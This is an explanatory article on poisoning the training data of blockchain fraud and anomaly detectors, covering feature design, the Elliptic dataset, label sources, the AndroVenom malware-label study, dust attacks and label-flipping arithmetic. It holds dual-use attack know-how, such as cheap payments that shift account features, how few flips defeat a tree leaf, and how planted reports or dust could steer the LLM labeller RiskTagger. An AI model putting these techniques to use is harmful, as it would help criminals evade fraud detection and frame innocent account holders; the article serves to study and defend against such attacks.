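# Poisoning the training data of blockchain fraud and anomaly detectors

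## What do blockchain fraud detectors learn from, and what is poisoning?

A blockchain fraud detector is a machine-learning model that scores transactions, accounts or programs on a blockchain for signs of fraud or abnormal behaviour. Investigators use the scores to find the few transactions worth examining, payment companies use them to decide which accounts to freeze, and operators of automated financial services use them to halt attacks in progress. The model learns its rules from past examples. Training-data poisoning means adding or altering training examples or labels so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. Blockchains are a special case because anyone can pay a small fee to add to the record that detectors learn from.

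### From ledger to alert

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on which transactions to add and in what order, without relying on a bank. Bitcoin, designed in 2008, mainly records payments. Ethereum, launched in 2015, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that any user can publish and that run when a transaction calls them, for instance to lend, swap or issue digital tokens. Anyone can download the whole record, which makes it attractive for machine learning. *Machine Learning on Blockchain Data* (Palaiokrassas, Bouraga and Tassiulas, 2024) classified 159 papers in the field, about half of which dealt with anomalies such as fraud.

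Users appear in the ledger as addresses, without names. An Ethereum address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits computed from a cryptographic key. A transaction is a signed instruction from an address to move coins or call a contract. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that most Bitcoin addresses are used for only two transactions, one to receive money and one to spend it, while Ethereum users keep the same address for a long time. An Ethereum account therefore gives a detector more history to learn from.

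Before a model can use any of this, someone has to turn it into features, which are numbers that describe each transaction or account. *Beyond Node Attributes* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies how to do this for Ethereum accounts. The method sorts every link into or out of an account into four groups, by direction and by type (a transfer of value or a call to a contract). For each group, it counts the links and adds up two quantities attached to them. This gives twelve numbers per account, which are put on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large accounts do not dominate. These numbers help because a phishing account collects money from many victims. In the paper's data, the median phishing account had 11 incoming link records and the median normal account had 2.

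The model converts the features into a score. The operator sets a threshold, and any score beyond it triggers an alert, which goes to an analyst or starts an automatic response.

A supervised detector learns from the features of examples that somebody has labelled illicit or legitimate. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit those labels, so false labels can corrupt it. An anomaly detector uses no labels. It learns what usual activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so an attacker who produces enough odd activity may, in principle, make that activity count as usual.

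### Three kinds of detector

Many detectors are tree ensembles. A decision tree sorts a case through yes-or-no tests on its features, and an ensemble combines the results of many trees. In *Detection of illicit accounts over the Ethereum blockchain*, Farrugia, Ellul and Azzopardi (2020) trained an XGBoost ensemble on 2,179 accounts that the Ethereum community had flagged for illegal activity and 2,502 normal ones. It classified 96.3% of accounts correctly on average, but almost half the accounts in the sample were illicit, a far higher share than in live traffic. The three most influential features were the time between an account's first and last transaction, its balance, and the smallest amount it had received. Anyone can lower the last of these by sending the account a smaller amount.

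A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a transaction or account by combining its features with those of its neighbours in the network of payments. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, applied a common type, the graph convolutional network, to Bitcoin transactions. Each layer of the network computes

H′ = σ(Â H W)

Here H is a table with one row of numbers per transaction. At the start, these numbers are the transaction's features. The matrix Â records which transactions are linked and also links each one to itself, so multiplying H by Â blends each row with its neighbours' rows. W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. After two layers, each row includes information from transactions up to two links away.

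A transaction's score thus depends partly on the features of other people's transactions, including unlabelled ones. In *Normalisation and Initialisation Strategies for Graph Neural Networks in Blockchain Anomaly Detection*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) leave unlabelled transactions in the graph during training so that their features can flow to their labelled neighbours.

Sequence models work on what happens inside a single transaction. When a transaction calls a smart contract, that contract may call others, and the full record of calls and changes to stored data is the execution trace. Gai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Large Language Models*, built an anomaly detector called BlockGPT on such traces. It first arranges the trace as a tree of contract calls, with every read, write and log message attached to the call that caused it. It then flattens the tree into a sequence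 of tokens, such as addresses, function names and rounded amounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The score of a transaction with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the log-probability of the whole sequence,

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and a low value means an unusual transaction. BlockGPT ranks all transactions of one application by this score and raises an alarm for a chosen percentage at the bottom.

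Gai and colleagues trained BlockGPT on 68 million Ethereum transactions, covering 124 applications that attackers had exploited. Of the 116 attacks in their results table, BlockGPT ranked 49 (42%) among the three most abnormal transactions of the victim contract. However, 23 of those 49 were on contracts with fewer than 100 transactions, where ranking in the top three is not hard. For contracts with more than 10,000 transactions, an alarm on the most abnormal 0.1% caught 7 of 29 attacks, with about 120 false alarms per contract. They tested the model on the same transactions they had trained it on, including the attacks. The test therefore measures how abnormal past attacks look compared with the transactions around them, which is easier than detecting a new attack. A detector trained without labels on a raw ledger also learns from whatever attackers have already written there.

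Tree ensembles remain competitive with the newer designs. Tran and colleagues tested a random forest, a tree ensemble that averages many separately trained trees, on 2,763 labelled Ethereum accounts with the twelve link statistics added. Its recall (the share of illicit cases flagged) was 97.0%, and its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate cases flagged) was 0.9%. On the same accounts, a GNN called GraphSAGE had a recall of 97.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.9%.

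### The Elliptic dataset

Much of the research on Bitcoin detectors relies on one dataset, which the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic released with the study by Weber and colleagues. The dataset contains 203,769 transactions and 234,355 links, which represent flows of bitcoin from one transaction to the next. About 2% of the transactions (4,545) are labeled illicit, 21% (42,019) are labeled licit, and the other 77% are unlabeled.

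The data fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart, from January 2016 to October 2017. Each step contains connected transactions that appeared within three hours of one another, and no links connect different steps. Every transaction has 166 features, of which 94 supposedly describe the transaction itself and 72 summarise its immediate neighbours. Researchers commonly train on the first 34 steps and test on the last 15, a period in which the mix of illicit activity has changed. On that split, Weber and colleagues' random forest found 67.0% of the illicit transactions with a precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) of 95.6%. Their graph convolutional network found 51.2% with a precision of 81.2%. The random forest's inputs included the neighbour summaries, so it also used information from the graph.

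The labels depend on who sent the money. A transaction counts as licit if its sender is, for example, an exchange or a miner, and as illicit if the sender is a scam, a ransomware group or a Ponzi scheme. Elliptic's investigators identified the senders using rules of thumb, and the company did not publish the list of entities. Outsiders therefore cannot check the labels, as Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* after reverse-engineering most of the dataset. Anyone who trains on it has to trust all 46,564 labels. The paper that introduced the dataset had nonetheless been cited 1,154 times by October 2026, according to Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*.

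Scores on Elliptic also tend to overstate how well a detector works, even with no attacker involved. Šafář and colleagues found that only 21 of the 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself. The rest summarise the histories of the addresses involved, including activity from after the test period, which a detector in real use could not have had as input.

### Poisoning, evasion and a scam with a similar name

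Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas in evasion the attacker changes an input at the time of use to fool a model whose training was clean. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate classes of attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In an evasion attack, a thief might split a stolen sum into many ordinary-looking payments so that a trained detector gives them low scores. This leaves the detector unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the thief gets a batch of similar payments into the next training set with the label "legitimate". If this works, the new detector will pass such payments from anyone until its operator retrains it on clean data. The boundary can blur over time on a blockchain, because a payment made to evade the current detector stays on the ledger and may become training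 data for the next one. The distinction is still clear in an experiment, because poisoning changes the data the model learns from, while evasion changes only the data it scores.

"Address poisoning" is a scam that targets people rather than training data. Wallet software often shortens addresses to their first and last few digits, and users copy them from their recent transactions. The scammer generates an address that matches a familiar one at both ends and plants it in the victim's history, for instance by sending a tiny payment from it. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who sent about $70 million in tokens to such an address in May 2024. Tsuchiya and colleagues found about 270 million attempts in the two years they studied. The scam works without any machine-learning model, but its transfers end up in the ledgers that detectors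 learn from.

### What real-time reliability means

To be reliable in real time, a detector must catch most illicit activity (high recall), raise few enough false alarms that someone can act on its alerts, and do both before the money is gone.

A detector on Ethereum can have very little time to raise an alarm before a transaction is confirmed. A transaction sent in the ordinary way waits in a public queue, the mempool, before it enters a block. In April 2022 an attacker drained the Beanstalk project with a transaction that was visible for about 30 seconds before confirmation. BlockGPT takes 0.16 seconds on average to rank a transaction, so Gai and colleagues argue that an alarm could have come in time to pause the contract. BlockGPT can also handle Ethereum's average volume. It can process 2,284 transactions a second in batches, while Dau and colleagues collected 1.4 billion ordinary Ethereum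 transactions from November 2022 to May 2025, or roughly 18 a second.

Some attackers, however, skip the public queue and send their transactions directly to the parties that assemble blocks. The thieves who robbed the Revest protocol in March 2022 sent four transactions this way over about 17 minutes. An outside detector could at best have caught the first one after it went through and helped stop the other three.

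False alarms are harder to keep down, because illicit transactions are so rare. Take an invented chain with 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 1,000 are illicit, and two detectors of different quality:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Illicit transactions flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Legitimate transactions flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
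| Total alerts a day | 5,895 | 20,580 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 3% |

Even the better detector is wrong in roughly 85 of every 100 alerts, although it flags only one legitimate transaction in 200. If poisoning turned detector A into detector B, analysts would face three and a half times as many alerts, with a third fewer real cases among them. The attacker would not need to hide any particular transaction, because analysts might never read the alert it triggered.

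Published results can hide this problem when attacks make up a larger share of the test data than they would in real use. *Defending the Peg* (2026) reports a neural network that detects attacks on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed price. Its recall was 97.7% and its accuracy 96.6% on data in which 5% of transactions were malicious. If the test set had the same share, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.4% and a precision of about 60%. On the invented chain above, where one transaction in a thousand is illicit, the same detector's precision would be under 3%.

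## How can false data reach the training set, and has it happened?

An attacker can corrupt a training example's features or its label. The features come from the ledger, which anyone can write to. The labels come from sources outside the ledger, such as investigators, websites that tag addresses, and other detectors.

### What the ledger guarantees

The computers that maintain a blockchain check that each transaction has a valid signature and that the sender has the money. Once they have agreed on a transaction, changing it is impractical, which is why people often call blockchains immutable. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) describes a system in which everyone can mathematically verify the legitimacy of transactions. Legitimacy here means only that a transaction follows the rules of the protocol, and a ransom payment can follow them as well as any other payment.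 The ledger does not record who owns an address or why money moved, so analysts have to infer how addresses are related from patterns of transactions (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *RiskTagger*).

Anyone can add transactions to a blockchain, but nobody can delete or rewrite old ones, so a thief cannot remove a theft from the history. Misleading transactions are also permanent. An operator can leave them out of a training set but cannot remove them from the chain.

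### The attacker's own transactions

The simplest way to get false data into the training set requires only an address with a little money. According to *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a basic transfer cost less than one US cent at the fees of 5 May 2026, and a few cents on typical days around that time. Ten thousand transfers would have cost less than $100 at the 5 May fees and a few hundred dollars on a typical day.

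This lets the attacker control features but not labels. That may be enough to poison an anomaly detector such as BlockGPT, and it gives the attacker some influence over a GNN through unlabelled neighbours. Against other supervised detectors, the attacker also needs a label.

Attackers can also change the features of other people's accounts, because a payment does not need the recipient's consent. In Tran and colleagues' Ethereum data, the median phishing account had nine more incoming link records than the median normal account. Nine tiny payments from different addresses, costing pennies in total, could close the gap on that one feature.

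An attacker cannot alter an old transaction, but can alter its features if the operator computes them from later history. Šafář and colleagues found that Elliptic computed its address-history features at a single late block, number 575,059, so any payment that reached an address before that block changed the features of the address's older transactions.

### Tags and scam reports

Many Ethereum labels come from the name tags that Etherscan, a website for looking up transactions, attaches to addresses. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum*, call its phishing tags the largest public source of their kind. Etherscan takes tags from third parties that it considers trustworthy. Planting a false tag would take effort rather than money, because an attacker would have to become one of these contributors, take over a contributor's account, or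 deceive a contributor with a plausible case.

An attacker would have few contributors to deceive. Chen and colleagues supplied 42.7% of the phishing addresses that the community reported to Etherscan between 31 December 2022 and 27 October 2023, and four other contributors supplied another 49.5%.

Some tags are mistaken or uninformative even without an attack. Chen and colleagues examined 5,130 addresses that Etherscan had tagged over ten weeks in 2023 and could not connect 506 of them, about 10%, to any phishing on Ethereum. Some had been used for phishing on other blockchains, and others were empty. A detector trained on Ethereum activity would be given these accounts as examples of phishing even though their features contain none.

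Public complaints go through even fewer checks. Chen and colleagues started their own dataset of phishing transactions from 101 complaints and reports on social media and security blogs, which they describe as lacking "authoritative verification". Anyone can write such a complaint for free. Two experts reviewed each of the 101, then examined up to 50 more transactions from each scammer's address, until they had 5,000 phishing transactions. Without the expert review, one false complaint could have added dozens of false labels. For the legitimate examples, the team took transactions from prominent investors and developers, relying on their reputation.

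### Rules that group addresses

Blockchain-intelligence companies use clustering rules to extend a label from one address to many. A common rule for Bitcoin assumes that all addresses funding the same transaction have the same owner, because spending from each address requires a signature. The assumption fails when several people combine their payments, as users of some privacy tools do. To exploit this rule against a stranger, an attacker would have to get the stranger to sign a joint transaction, which is much harder than sending an unwanted payment.

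*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) measured how well such labelling works in ordinary conditions. It compared address labels from Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from three illicit services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, while false positives stayed below 0.5%. Chainalysis rarely attributed an address to these services wrongly, but it could miss many that belonged to them. If an operator treats every untagged address as legitimate, the missed addresses are falsely labelled as legitimate.

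One wrong address label can also become many wrong transaction labels in a dataset such as Elliptic, which labels transactions by their sender.

### Labels from language models

RiskTagger, built by Lin and colleagues, uses a large language model to do much of the labelling that people would otherwise do. The model first reads news and incident reports and extracts facts such as the address that received stolen money. The system then downloads that address's transactions, and the model rates the address as high, medium, low or no risk. If the rating is high, the system does the same for the addresses that received money from it.

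Lin and colleagues tried RiskTagger on the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, where it labelled 1,246 accounts as suspicious. They compared its ratings with those of experts on a sample of 113 accounts, including some it had rated normal. The ratings matched for 95 accounts (84.1%). In 17 of the 18 disagreements, RiskTagger's rating was one level lower than the experts'. In the other, it rated one of Bybit's own addresses as high risk. The expert ratings relied partly on existing labels, because any account that Etherscan had tagged as part of the hack automatically counted as high risk.

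An attacker could try to mislead such a system with a false incident report that names an innocent address. Publishing one costs almost nothing, but the operator would have to choose it as a source. An attacker could also influence the model by sending payments. In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasons for a high rating included 21 incoming payments of less than 0.001 ether, Ethereum's currency, which it flagged as a possible attempt to hide where money came from. Anyone could have sent those payments, but the rating was also based on the account having received 10,000 ether from one source and passed it on within a day. The evaluation used the real case without planted reports or payments, so it does not measure how easily an attacker could steer the labels.

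### Shared datasets

To poison a shared dataset, an attacker would have to alter the publisher's file or get researchers to download an altered copy. This is probably harder than planting a tag, but a single change would reach everyone who uses the file.

Outsiders can now detect changes to most of the features in the Elliptic dataset. Šafář and colleagues worked out the meaning of 91 of the 94 local features and 60 of the 72 neighbour summaries, then recomputed them from the Bitcoin ledger. The results exactly matched the published values. Outsiders still can't check the labels this way, so the share of wrong labels is unknown.

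A normal test might not reveal wrong labels either. Šafář and colleagues found addresses that appear in both the training and the test data. If Elliptic had mislabelled one of these addresses, the test would mark a detector correct for repeating the wrong label it had learned.

Later datasets build on earlier ones and on files from third parties. Elliptic++ extends the Elliptic dataset by labeling addresses, and it starts from the same transactions. To recompute its features, Liang and colleagues used a table from the data-sharing site Kaggle that matches 202,804 of Elliptic's anonymous entries to real Bitcoin transactions.

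### A detector's own verdicts

Labels can also come from another detector, or from an earlier version of the same one. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule-based detector, ran it on 300 days of Ethereum transactions, and submitted the phishing addresses they identified to Etherscan. A detector trained on Etherscan's tags therefore learns partly from the output of those rules.

The rules were accurate in the cases that the team could check. The team reviewed the roughly 12,000 alerts from one month of 2023 and found 84 false alarms. But the month's 31 million transactions were far too many to search by hand for missed cases, so the team looked for misses only among addresses that Etherscan had already tagged as phishing. A scam that neither the detector nor Etherscan had flagged would not have counted as an error.

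An attacker can exploit this kind of reuse if the operator labels transactions that raised no alert as "legitimate". The attacker then has to get transactions past the current detector, which takes most of the effort, and wait for the next round of training.

### Fake malware labels on Android

Research on Android malware shows how an attacker can get a false label from an honest labeller. The website VirusTotal scans uploaded files with dozens of commercial antivirus engines and stores the files and results. Researchers and security companies often collect malware from it and count a file as malicious if enough engines flag it.

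Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, exploited this practice with a method called AndroVenom. They added a small file that antivirus engines already recognise as malware to legitimate apps, in a place where it did not affect the apps' behaviour and that common feature extraction programs do not read. In a training set, such an app would keep its legitimate features but carry a malicious label. The effect is like label flipping, except that the attacker does not need to edit the label directly.

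The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every one triggered alerts, from 13 of the 62 engines on average. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

Lan and colleagues simulated the next step, poisoning a malware detector, to avoid contaminating real datasets. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. In one attack, they relabelled randomly chosen legitimate apps as malware. In another, they targeted TikTok by adding five slightly altered copies of its features, labelled as malware, to the training set. These copies made up 0.015% of the training data.

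The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data. The recall figures use a threshold that allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last two columns show how often the detector flagged the real TikTok app at two thresholds after training on the five copies.

| Detector | Recall, clean data | Recall, 1% poisoned | Recall, 10% poisoned | TikTok flagged, 0.1% false positives | TikTok flagged, 1% false positives |
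|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 60% | 80% |
| Random forest on call sequences | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 90% | 100% |
| Random forest on call graphs | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 80% | 100% |

The paper presents 1% poisoned data as enough to disable a detector, but the table does not support this well. At that rate, each model's recall fell by less than the standard deviation between runs. At 10%, the neural network missed almost all malware, while the random forest on call graphs lost only five points of recall. The attack on TikTok is more convincing, since five examples were enough to make most of the models flag the app. A filter that removes examples whose nearest neighbours have a different label did not help much. With 100 mislabelled copies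 in the training set and the threshold at 1% false positives, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time, because the copies were each other's neighbours and had the same false label.

The same weakness can exist on a blockchain if a labeller reacts to a marker instead of to behaviour. The marker could be a payment from an address known to belong to criminals. This is easier to plant than a file in an app, because the payment enters the target's own history and the target cannot refuse or delete it. Lan and colleagues had to use copies of the TikTok app because they could not change the one that TikTok distributes.

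Other parts of the attack do not carry over to blockchain detectors. VirusTotal scans whatever anyone uploads and shows the result, so an attacker can keep trying until something works. Etherscan relies on trusted contributors, which makes that harder. AndroVenom also kept its marker out of the features, whereas a payment is part of an account's features unless the operator filters it out. Half of the apps in the experiment were malicious, far more than the share of illicit transactions on a typical ledger, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how a blockchain detector would perform.

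### Evidence from live blockchains

Attackers already write misleading transactions to blockchains in large numbers. In address poisoning, for example, scammers plant lookalike addresses in people's payment histories. Chen and colleagues counted 888,744 such transactions on Ethereum in a 300-day period starting at the end of 2022. These transactions reached 3,132,607 addresses, and the scammers paid 4,023 ether in fees, or about 0.0045 ether per transaction.

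Tsuchiya and colleagues found 270 million attempts in two years, about 17.4 million of them on Ethereum. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* lists the other 252.7 million under BSC, a blockchain with much lower fees. The two studies define their counts differently. Tsuchiya and colleagues counted transfers, several of which can fit into one transaction, and found only 1.3 million target addresses on Ethereum.

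The spam grew after an upgrade called Fusaka lowered Ethereum's fees in December 2025. The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) cites Andrey Sergeenkov's analysis of 101 tokens, in which tiny "dust" transactions rose from about 30,000 to 167,000 a day. Talos' *State of the Network 349* estimates that dust in stablecoins rose from 3–5% to 10–15% of all Ethereum transactions. Some small payments are genuine, but a detector trained on a random sample of transactions from that period would have received a lot of dust, much of it from scammers. None of these sources reports harm to a detector.

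A prank in August 2022 came closer to label manipulation. On 8 August, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. The next day, someone used the service to send small amounts of ether to well-known people and organisations. CoinDesk's *Someone Is Trolling Celebs by Sending ETH From Tornado Cash* (2022) lists the head of the exchange Coinbase, the television host Jimmy Fallon and a wallet for donations to Ukraine among the recipients.

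The security firm PeckShield counted more than 600 addresses that received such payments, according to Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’*, which puts each payment at 0.01 ether, then worth about $19. The Block's *Crypto notables are being sent ETH from sanctioned Tornado Cash wallets* gives 0.1 ether, as does one recipient, the entrepreneur Justin Sun, in a post quoted by ForkLog. The prank therefore cost between $12,000 and $116,000, plus fees.

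Some automated systems treated the recipients as suspicious. The website of the lending service Aave blocked Sun's address as "associated with one or more blocked activities". Aave used data from the compliance company TRM Labs, which identified every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including those that had only received dust. Aave later said the data were correct but its website had applied them wrongly. Blockworks reports that the websites of two other services, Uniswap and Balancer, also blocked users TRM Labs had flagged.

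The ledger correctly showed that the recipients had received money from Tornado Cash, but the websites misinterpreted this. The law was not much clearer. According to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*, the Treasury said that the sanctions technically covered unsolicited payments too, so recipients had to report them, but that it would not prioritise action over late reports.

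The websites applied a fixed rule to live data, so this was not training-data poisoning, and Aave could fix the problem without retraining anything. But if a company had saved the blocked accounts as examples of illicit ones, its next detector would have learned from hundreds of false labels.

None of these studies or news reports describes an attacker corrupting a blockchain detector through its training data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their training data, and outsiders who notice a wrong alert usually cannot tell whether an attacker or an ordinary labelling mistake caused it.

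## How do false labels change what a detector learns?

In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels of training examples and leaves their features alone. The damage depends on how many labels change, which ones, and what type of model learns from them.

### One leaf of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts accounts into groups, called leaves, by their results on a series of tests. In a simple tree, every account in a leaf gets the same score, which is the share of illicit accounts among the leaf's training examples. If a leaf has 40 illicit and 10 licit training accounts, its score is 40/50 = 0.80, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags every new account that lands there.

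Suppose an attacker flips 20 of the 40 illicit labels to licit. The leaf now has 20 illicit and 30 licit examples, and its score falls to 0.40. An attacker who cannot change existing labels could instead create 60 accounts that behave like those in the leaf and get them labelled licit. The score is then 40/110, or about 0.36. Either way, the detector stops flagging accounts of this kind.

Even fewer changes would bring the score below 0.5. Sixteen flips lower it to 0.48, and 31 added accounts lower it to 0.49. A flip reduces the difference between the illicit and licit counts by two, twice as much as an addition, because it removes an illicit example and adds a licit one. In general, the score of a leaf with *i* illicit and *l* licit examples falls below 0.5 after more than (*i* − *l*)/2 flips or more than *i* − *l* additions.

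Neither formula depends on the size of the rest of the training set, so poisoning takes few flips when illicit labels are scarce. If this leaf belonged to a tree trained on a million accounts, 16 flips would be 0.0016% of the labels. Illicit examples are scarce in the Elliptic dataset too. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) counts 29,894 labelled transactions in the usual training period, of which 11.6%, or about 3,470, are illicit. An attacker who flipped 5% of all the labels, choosing only illicit ones, would remove 43% of the illicit examples. The same number of flips in the licit class would remove less than 6% of the licit examples.

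An attacker may be able to get fraudulent-looking accounts labelled licit without access to the labels. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes how fraudsters on online platforms try out new accounts and abandon many of them. An abandoned account can look fraudulent without having done anything that would justify a ban, so it may keep a legitimate label. The paper suggests that fraudsters may sometimes do this deliberately to poison datasets.

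A full detector's predictions are harder to change than a single leaf's. Retraining rebuilds the tree, and the new tree may separate the 60 new accounts from the old ones if they differ in some feature. An ensemble also combines many trees that each group the accounts differently.

### The attacker's problem in general

Researchers usually write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. For label flipping, the attacker looks for

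max over ỹ of G(θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), ỹᵢ),

while changing at most εn labels.

The training set has n examples. Example i has features xᵢ, a true label yᵢ and a label after the attack ỹᵢ, which equals yᵢ unless the attacker has flipped it. The full list of labels after the attack is ỹ. A detector with parameters θ gives example i the score f_θ(xᵢ), and the loss ℓ measures how far that score is from the label. The inner problem is the operator's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ\* with the lowest total loss on the supplied labels. The poisoning rate ε limits the attacker's changes, and G measures what the attacker gains from the trained detector. If the attacker adds examples instead of flipping labels, the sum runs over the original and added examples together.

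An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy sets G to the average loss on all test cases, while one who wants to protect chosen accounts sets it to the loss on those accounts alone, measured against their true label, "illicit". The second attack can be hard to notice in a normal test, because wrongly clearing 40 accounts in a test set of a million lowers the detector's accuracy by only 0.004 percentage points.

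Finding the best set of labels to flip is usually infeasible, because the attacker would have to train a new model for every possible set. There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000, so attackers use approximations. A survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describes one that multiplied a classifier's error rate by 6.0 on images of handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. That attacker knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm.

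### An intrusion detector for supply chains

*Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) flipped training labels for several types of model. The models had to separate normal network connections from attacks in KDD Cup 1999, a dataset based on a simulated military network. The study used no ledger transactions, despite its title.

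The team chose which labels to flip in two ways. Random flipping used a rate that the paper gives as 20% in most places and 10% in another. Distance-based flipping changed the labels of examples near the decision boundary, the line where a model switches from "normal" to "attack". The table shows F1 scores on the test data. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and 1 is a perfect score.

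| Model | Clean labels | Random flips | Distance-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.725 |
| Random forest | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| XGBoost | 0.828 | 0.866 | 0.840 |

The paper states that random flipping made all the models worse, but three of these four scores went up. The team ran each model once per condition, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. They also tested random flips on an eight-layer neural network, whose F1 on attacks fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

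Distance-based flipping did much more damage to two of the models than their F1 scores show. The support vector classifier flagged every connection, so its recall was 100% and its precision was 57%, the share of attacks in the test data. Logistic regression flagged almost 99% of the normal connections. Both kept an F1 above 0.7 only because attacks were common in the test data. On a ledger where one transaction in a thousand is illicit, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.002.

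Butt and colleagues conclude that logistic regression was the most resilient model and random forest the most vulnerable, but their own results for distance-based flipping suggest the opposite. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also suggests the opposite. When up to 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were flipped, logistic regression lost up to 7 percentage points of accuracy, while random forest lost less than one.

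Logistic regression draws a single straight boundary through all the data, so flipped labels close to it can shift predictions everywhere. In a decision tree, a flipped label mainly affects the leaf where the example lands, but that can still be enough for an attacker who only needs to change one leaf.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Every large set of fraud labels contains mistakes, and researchers often simulate them by flipping labels at random. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this random noise from adversarial flips, which depend on the data because the attacker picks them to do the most harm.

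Random flips mostly hit the larger class. In Elliptic's training period, flipping 5% of labels at random would turn about 1,320 licit transactions into "illicit" ones and only about 170 illicit transactions into "licit" ones. About 29% of the examples labelled illicit would then be false, which would probably cause more false alarms. A thief trying to avoid detection would instead flip only illicit labels to licit. A test with random flips can therefore miss the most important harm, even at the same poisoning rate.

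Honest labelling mistakes also follow patterns. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) studies "hidden fraud", cases that investigators have not caught. These cases are wrongly labelled legitimate, and the error is more likely for some companies than others. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that Elliptic's unlabelled transactions may include illicit ones, so counting them all as licit would add the same bias.

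Systematic mistakes can do more damage than random ones. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* (2023) trained detectors of malicious network traffic on 500 examples, of which 20–40% had wrong labels. Some of the errors imitated a crude labelling rule, marking normal connections as malicious if the website was not among the million most popular. With realistic errors like these, one existing detector's F1 was 30% lower on average than with random errors, while the F1 of the paper's own method hardly changed. A blockchain labeller that misreads one type of account would make errors like these even without an attacker.

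The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 5% of labels cut the recall of an insurance-fraud detector from 88% to 47%. The experiment comes from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), which also reports that accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5% and F1 for fraud from 0.83 to 0.42. These figures imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it. The two tests therefore probably used different cases or labels, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the poisoned training data.

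### Label poisoning of graph neural networks

GNNs often learn from only a few labels in a large graph, which helps an attacker. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) attacked simpler graph models that pass labels from labelled nodes to unlabelled ones. On every dataset, the attacks tended to do less damage when more nodes were labelled, because the correct labels could offset a few false ones.

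In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) re-examined the published attacks and found six faults in how researchers had tested them. Two concerned the validation set, the labelled examples that an operator uses to choose a model's settings. Earlier tests had left its labels clean and made it much larger than the training set, but an operator with that many clean labels would train on them. On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 research papers linked by citations, the tests used 500 clean validation labels and 140 training labels.

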